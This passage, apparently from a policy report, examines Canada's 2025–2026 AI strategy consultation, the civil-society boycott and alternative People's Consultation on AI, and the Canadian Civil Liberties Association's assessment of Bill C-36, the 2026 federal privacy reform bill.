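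The signatories demanded a new deadline of 2 February 2026, a more representative task force able to confront the threats AI posed to people and communities, and a rewritten survey without leading questions. They listed ten kinds of harm, from wage discrimination by algorithm to data centres' water use, and argued that 30 days was too short for anyone to respond properly to such a broad subject. Recalling the "similarly flawed" consultation on AIDA, they refused to take part in this one and announced their own.

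CCLA is not on the published list of signatories, which has 41 organisations and 123 individuals. Six of the nine organisations behind the May 2025 letter are on it, including OpenMedia, ICLMG and the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, which is a separate body from CCLA. The number of signatories had reached 275 by the following March, so CCLA may have signed later. Signing also meant boycotting the questionnaire, which may be why CCLA is not on the list.

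The government did not extend the public deadline. It had little time to do so, because the signatories released their letter on 31 October, the day the questionnaire closed (Carson 2026, *People's Consultation on AI*). It did make one change to the task force, adding a law student after Black academics protested in a different letter that the group had no Black member (Scassa, *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*).

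### The government's defence

Solomon's communications director, Peter Wall, replied to the critics in January 2026 that the process was "broad and multi-channel". He said the government had held roundtables and informal discussions in addition to the questionnaire and the task force, and had kept in touch with civil society organisations, researchers and labour representatives. The department's best evidence was the size of the response. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) counts over 11,300 respondents, more than for any earlier consultation in the department's history, and close to 300 separate policy papers and letters.

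That is an improvement on how the government had prepared AIDA. ISED also published the raw answers and all 32 task force reports, which Scassa thought should become standard practice. But a high total does not show that 30 days was enough. Solomon had put the number of participants at 6,500 on 24 October, so over 40 per cent of all participants responded in the last week. This suggests that interest had not run out, although people often answer just before a deadline.

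The government also gained little by rushing. The task force reports came out only in early February 2026, around the deadline the protesters had wanted, and the strategy was still unfinished.

CCLA's complaint that AI was assessing the answers "rather than public officials" was partly right. ISED sorted the answers with several language models, including one from Cohere, and reused some of the models' wording in its summary. But human reviewers checked the work, and the department reported a success rate of at least 90 per cent in classifying answers.

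More seriously, the summary seldom shows how many people held a given view. *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that when BetaKit asked how the department had weighted the responses, the minister's office did not explain. Respondents called for strict regulation of generative AI, penalties and strict liability laws, but Scassa points out that the summary's conclusion reduces this to a "general consensus" on transparency, accountability and governance, supported by certification standards, audits and AI literacy. She argues that without a law behind them, such tools amount to little more than self-regulation.

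Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, found that ISED's summary of the task force reports similarly played down disagreement. Some members wanted regulation quickly and others feared that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms, but ISED presented trust as an agreed aim. Geist, who had signed the May 2025 letter, himself relied on AI summaries of the reports, so his comparison is suggestive at best. He could make the comparison only because ISED had published the original reports.

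Opinion polls are a better guide to what the public wanted than a questionnaire that people chose to fill in. A Leger poll in August 2025 found that 85 per cent of respondents thought governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use. In November, North Poll Strategies asked 1,687 people whether they would rather the government be sceptical of AI and protect Canadians from harm, or support it for the sake of the economy, and 60 per cent chose scepticism.

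The sprint would not have fully met the letter's fourth recommendation even if it had been longer and better balanced, because it concerned a strategy for the whole AI sector, with regulation as a small part, and respondents had no proposed AI law to comment on. Solomon's promise in June to consult before introducing new AI rules was a separate commitment.

### The People's Consultation on AI

CCLA did join the alternative that the protesters had announced, the People's Consultation on AI, which opened on 21 January 2026. *People's Consultation on AI offers alternative to 30-day public consultation* (Carolino, 2026) lists CCLA among the organisations that launched it. The launch release, which CCLA published on its website, criticised the sprint's short deadline, its industry-heavy task force and a survey that put economic benefits ahead of harms.

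Anyone could send in a submission in English or French, from notes of a neighbourhood discussion to an expert analysis. The organisers asked whether Canada should adopt AI as well as how to govern it. They supplied a template, optional questions for people with different levels of knowledge, and a guide for groups that wanted to hold local discussions. They promised to publish the submissions and send them to the government. The original deadline of 15 March gave people almost eight weeks, and the organisers later extended it to 23 March.

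The consultation's format attracted some people whom the protest letter had put off. Marita (2026), writing to fellow members of an advisory group, recalled that the group had declined to sign the letter because its wording seemed to rule out any benefits from AI. The group still took part in the consultation.

Tamir Israel, director of CCLA's privacy, surveillance and technology programme, said in the release that people were adopting AI with "a concerning disregard for the negative impacts". He thought these impacts fell hardest on groups already in a precarious position. He mentioned work, education and state policing, and called for an "informed strategy", but did not propose any particular law.

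On 30 March the organisers sent 65 submissions to Carney, Joly and Solomon, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Several were about lost jobs and income. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory human rights assessments for public-sector AI, and one group suggested taxing corporations that profit from adopting AI. Twelve submissions came out of local discussions, according to a second email from Marita (2026).

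CCLA does not appear to have made a submission of its own. The closest to its 2023 position is ICLMG's submission, in which ICLMG called for the law itself to define high-impact systems, cover harm to groups, and include no exemption for national security. ICLMG went further than CCLA's position by proposing a list of banned uses, including live facial recognition by police in public places. CCLA helped launch the consultation, but that does not make ICLMG's proposals CCLA's own.

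Sixty-five submissions cannot show what Canadians in general think. The boycott also made it easier for ISED to report a consensus because, as the organisers told ministers, these views were missing from the sprint. Some civil society groups did take part, contrary to what the protest letter implied. ISED's summary covers papers from non-governmental organisations that asked for comprehensive regulation and independent audits. In July 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) opened another public consultation, on AI transparency alone, which was closer to the single, defined issue that the May 2025 signatories had wanted.

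## The 2026 privacy bill and CCLA's judgement of it

On 15 June 2026 Evan Solomon tabled Bill C-36, which would replace the privacy rules in PIPEDA with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. According to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), it was the third attempt in six years to reform those rules, after bills that died in 2021 and 2025.

Eleven days earlier Carney had launched *AI for All*, the national AI strategy that Solomon had promised for the end of 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, the strategy proposed to address AI's risks through targeted laws, including privacy reform, instead of a general AI act. The government presented the privacy bill as a "cornerstone" of this strategy, reasoning that people with more control over their data would trust and use AI tools more.

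Bill C-36 contains no equivalent of AIDA and creates no tribunal, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. A separate bill from the same month, the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), would impose safety duties on social media platforms and chatbot services. To that extent, the government followed the May 2025 joint letter, which asked for separate bills and early privacy reform.

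### What the bill would change

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), as Solomon tabled it, keeps consent as the basic rule. A company would have to explain in plain language what data it wanted to collect, why, and the foreseeable consequences, and would normally need the person's express consent (section 15). Even with consent, the company could use the data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate (section 12). People could see their data, correct errors and ask for deletion. The act would cover commercial activity and the staff of federally regulated businesses such as banks, but not federal government institutions, which have their own privacy law (section 6).

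The bill would also require companies to publish a general account of any automated system they use to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on people (section 62). Anyone affected could ask for an explanation of the result, including the type of data used, its source and the main factors, and could send written comments to an employee able to review the result (section 63). The bill's definition of these systems includes those that only assist human judgement, so a bank could not avoid these duties by having a loan officer approve each recommendation.

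The largest change is in enforcement. The Privacy Commissioner can investigate companies under PIPEDA but cannot fine them. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, describes a system in which a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada would oversee the act. One of its members, the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would investigate complaints, audit companies and issue notices of contravention, which could contain orders and penalties. The wider commission would review disputed notices, and companies could appeal certain decisions to the Federal Court.

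The law firm Hicks Morley puts the maximum penalty at $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious offences, fines could reach $25 million or 5 per cent. New offences would include disobeying the commission's orders and, with some exceptions, identifying people from de-identified data.

This is one way to resolve the dispute that stalled Bill C-27. The 2026 bill has no tribunal, and the official who investigates a company could also set a penalty, as the opposition had wanted. But a company could still get a second hearing before going to court, from the commissioner's colleagues instead of a tribunal.

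### How much is new

CCLA published its response on 16 June, the day after Solomon tabled the bill. It welcomed the "much over-due enforcement mechanisms" and the transparency rule for algorithms, but thought that other provisions weakened them. It also accused the government of presenting old rights as new, saying that the right to deletion, the protections for children and the ban on inappropriate practices "simply re-state" measures that had been in federal law for over 25 years.

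The complaint is most convincing on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to charge individual customers more. Solomon's bill relies mainly on section 12's reasonable-person test, which PIPEDA already contains. The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* reported that the details of the restrictions were still missing. Section 18 would stop companies from using its business exceptions to influence someone's behaviour or decisions, which might rule out some personalised prices. But a company that had obtained consent would not need those exceptions.

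CCLA's point is weaker on deletion. PIPEDA already limits how long companies may keep data and lets people withdraw consent, but section 54 would add a procedure. A company that received a written request would have to delete the data as soon as feasible and make sure its service providers did the same. It would have to give written reasons for any refusal. It could refuse if deletion would unduly harm the business and that harm outweighed the potential harm to the person, but it would have to report that refusal to the commission. OpenMedia, which otherwise attacks the bill in its *Fix Bill C-36* campaign, welcomes the stronger consent and deletion rights.

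The bill also protects children more explicitly than before. Section 2(1) would define sensitive information to include the data of anyone under 18, health information, and biometric data that can uniquely identify someone. CCLA had asked for such a definition in 2023 but does not credit the government for it in its statement. The bill does not list financial data, which CCLA had also wanted included, but the list is not exhaustive.

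The bill recognises privacy as a "fundamental right", but CCLA also dismissed this recognition as "purely rhetorical". Section 5, the bill's purpose clause, contains almost exactly the wording CCLA requested in 2023. Courts read the rest of an act in light of its purpose clause, so the change could help a complainant in a close case. But it would not override the exceptions in later sections, and section 5 still sets the right alongside organisations' need for data.

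CCLA also wrote that other provisions would create a "new imperative" to treat personal data as a commodity. The commercial aim is not new, since Department of Justice Canada describes the act as one that "continues to support and promote digital commerce". CCLA may have been thinking of sections 77, 86 and 90, which set factors for the commission, its commissioner and its privacy division to take into account. OpenMedia objected that regulators would have to weigh privacy against other considerations. Tamir Israel probably meant these sections when he said that the bill made commercial interests and trade obligations core considerations in applying the law.

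### Consent and de-identified data

Israel's most serious charge was that businesses could "ignore consent requirements and retain personal data indefinitely if superficially de-identified". The bill distinguishes anonymising data from de-identifying it. To anonymise data, a company must change it irreversibly, so that there is no reasonably foreseeable risk of anyone identifying the person. The act would not apply to anonymised data. To de-identify data, a company need only alter it, for instance by removing names, so that nobody can identify the person directly, though some risk of identification remains.

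The first half of the charge is largely correct. A company could de-identify personal data without consent (section 20) and then use it for internal research, analysis and development without telling anyone (section 21). Training an AI model on customer records would plausibly qualify. Section 75 supports this reading, because it lets companies re-identify people to test the fairness and accuracy of models developed with de-identified data. But section 21 covers only internal use, so a company that wanted to sell the data would need consent or another exception.

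The second half is overstated. De-identified data would remain personal information under section 2(2), and section 52, which makes no exception for such data, would require companies to dispose of personal information once they no longer needed it for their purposes or to meet legal obligations. But companies would define those purposes themselves, and research can go on for a long time. The people concerned could do little about this, because their rights to see, correct and delete data would not cover de-identified data. Unless the regulator intervened, the data could therefore stay on a company's servers for decades, even though the bill does not authorise this.

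The word "superficially" is only partly fair. Section 74 would require companies to consider the risk of re-identification and match their safeguards to the sensitivity of the data. Section 75 would prohibit re-identification, with ten exceptions. One applies whenever the company could use the data under section 18, which contains the main business exceptions to consent.

CCLA called those exceptions broad, and had asked Parliament to remove several of them from Bill C-27. The most important one, which covers activities in which a company has a "legitimate interest", is back as section 18(3). Blakes' *Third time's the charm* compares it to a provision of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and notes that a company must first record its interest, assess the effects on privacy and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A reasonable person would also have to expect the activity.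 These limits are real, but the European law also gives people a right to object, while section 18(3) would let companies act without people's knowledge. Section 18(2) would let the government add further business activities by regulation, the kind of open-ended power that CCLA had opposed in AIDA.

These rules would not have excused the shopping-centre cameras. Section 21 covers the use of data but not its collection, so Cadillac Fairview would have needed another basis for capturing faces. Legitimate interest would probably have failed too, since shoppers who never noticed a camera could hardly have expected one to analyse them. The company would have needed express consent, as it already did under PIPEDA, and the new commissioner could have ordered it to comply. A mall that lawfully films shoppers for security, however, could later de-identify the footage and study its customers without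 asking them, provided a reasonable person would consider the purpose appropriate.

### The loss of the Privacy Commissioner

The existing Privacy Commissioner would lose oversight of the private sector altogether and concentrate on how the federal government handles personal information, as Solomon confirmed in Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026). CCLA objected to the "dilution" of the commissioner's role, a word that understates the change.

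Senior officials explained that privacy and technology regulation overlap heavily. Rules on children's data, for example, concern both a child's privacy and how a platform designs its service. This argument has some merit, because a chatbot company might otherwise have to satisfy two regulators on the same question. But section 80 already provides for agreements between the new commission and other regulators, such as the Commissioner of Competition, and the government could have handled the overlap with the Privacy Commissioner in the same way. Its solution would also split some investigations that the Privacy Commissioner can currently conduct alone. If police obtained personal data from a company, one regulator would examine the police and another the company.

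OpenMedia was more worried about the new commission's independence. Both houses of Parliament must approve a Privacy Commissioner's appointment, but cabinet would appoint the commission. OpenMedia also objected that the commission would report to Solomon, who is responsible for attracting AI investment. Under section 3, cabinet would choose the minister in charge of the act, with the minister of industry as the default. Either way, the minister would probably also be promoting the industry, and CCLA had made the same complaint about AIDA.

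The new arrangement is still better than AIDA's, which kept the commissioner inside the minister's own department. For privacy, however, the relevant comparison is with the existing Privacy Commissioner, and on that comparison CCLA and OpenMedia have the better argument. The government could have given the Privacy Commissioner the power to impose fines, roughly as the opposition proposed in 2024.

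### Political parties, police and AI

CCLA complains that federal political parties would remain outside any meaningful privacy law. That is accurate for this bill, because section 6 applies mainly to commercial activity and most of what parties do with data about voters is not commercial.

CCLA also said that the bill lacked "any transparency or oversight" for police's growing use of company data. Its web page links this point to a brief that Kate Robertson sent to the industry committee in the previous Parliament. Section 43 would let a company give personal data to an investigating agency without the person's knowledge, if the agency asked for it and identified its legal authority. Section 44 would let a company volunteer data that it reasonably believed related to a breach of the law. Under sections 46 and 47, a suspicion that the data was relevant to national security would be enough.

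The Department of Justice Canada replied to such concerns in August. It wrote that these rules were the same as in PIPEDA, that agencies would still need a separate legal basis for obtaining the data, and that the Privacy Commissioner would continue to oversee them. Companies could also sometimes tell the people affected. CCLA was therefore wrong if it meant that no oversight would exist, but right that the bill adds very little. Section 62 lists what companies would have to publish about their handling of data, but it does not include the number of police requests. Without such figures, the public cannot tell how often police use this route.

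On AI, CCLA found a "marked absence of any effective protections". The right to an explanation is the main exception, though a modest one. If a bank refused someone a loan, they could learn which factors counted against them, but they could not insist on a human decision, and the bank would not have to test its system for bias beforehand. Each applicant would see only their own result, so the harms to groups that CCLA had raised in 2023 would remain hard to detect.

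The general privacy rules would still restrict AI companies, which would need consent or an exception to use personal data. Bill C-34 would add duties for chatbots, so CCLA's description fits the privacy bill better than the government's programme as a whole. CCLA also gave thin evidence for "well-documented harms", linking the phrase to the release that launched the People's Consultation on AI. That release came out before anyone had sent in a submission. The facial recognition cases in CCLA's 2023 brief would have been stronger evidence.

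The table compares the bill with requests that CCLA had made earlier, alone or with others.

| Request | Who made it | Result | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate privacy reform from a general AI law | CCLA with others, 2023 to 2025 | Met | No AI act in the bill; sections 62 and 63 cover automated decisions |
| Recognise privacy as a fundamental human right | CCLA, 2023 | Partly met | Section 5, beside organisations' need for data |
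| Define sensitive information and include biometrics | CCLA, 2023 | Met | Section 2(1) |
| Remove the legitimate-interest exception | CCLA, 2023 | Unmet | Section 18(3) |
| Make oversight independent | CCLA, 2023 | Partly met | Sections 76 to 91 set up the regulator, but see section 3 on the minister |
| Require companies to prevent AI harms, including bias and harm to groups | CCLA, 2023 | Unmet | Sections 62 and 63 require only transparency and a chance to comment |

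CCLA gained most on the structure of the legislation, where it had the most allies. The legitimate-interest exception has now survived two bills.

### Progress through Parliament

By 25 August 2026 the bill had completed only first reading, which involves no debate, according to Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). The House rose for the summer four days after Solomon tabled the bill and was due back on 21 September, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* (2026). No committee had begun to study the bill, so CCLA had not yet been able to press its objections at a hearing. The government had not promised a general AI bill, but in July it had opened its consultation on AI transparency.

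The privacy bill also depends on Bill C-34, which would create the Digital Safety Commission. An expanded version of that commission would be the privacy regulator, so a long dispute over social media and chatbots could leave the privacy act without an enforcer unless Parliament amended it. The signatories of the May 2025 letter had wanted separate bills partly to prevent this kind of delay.

Even if the bill passed quickly, it would not take effect for years. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites Michael Geist's estimate of about 2030. Until then, the Privacy Commissioner would continue to enforce PIPEDA.
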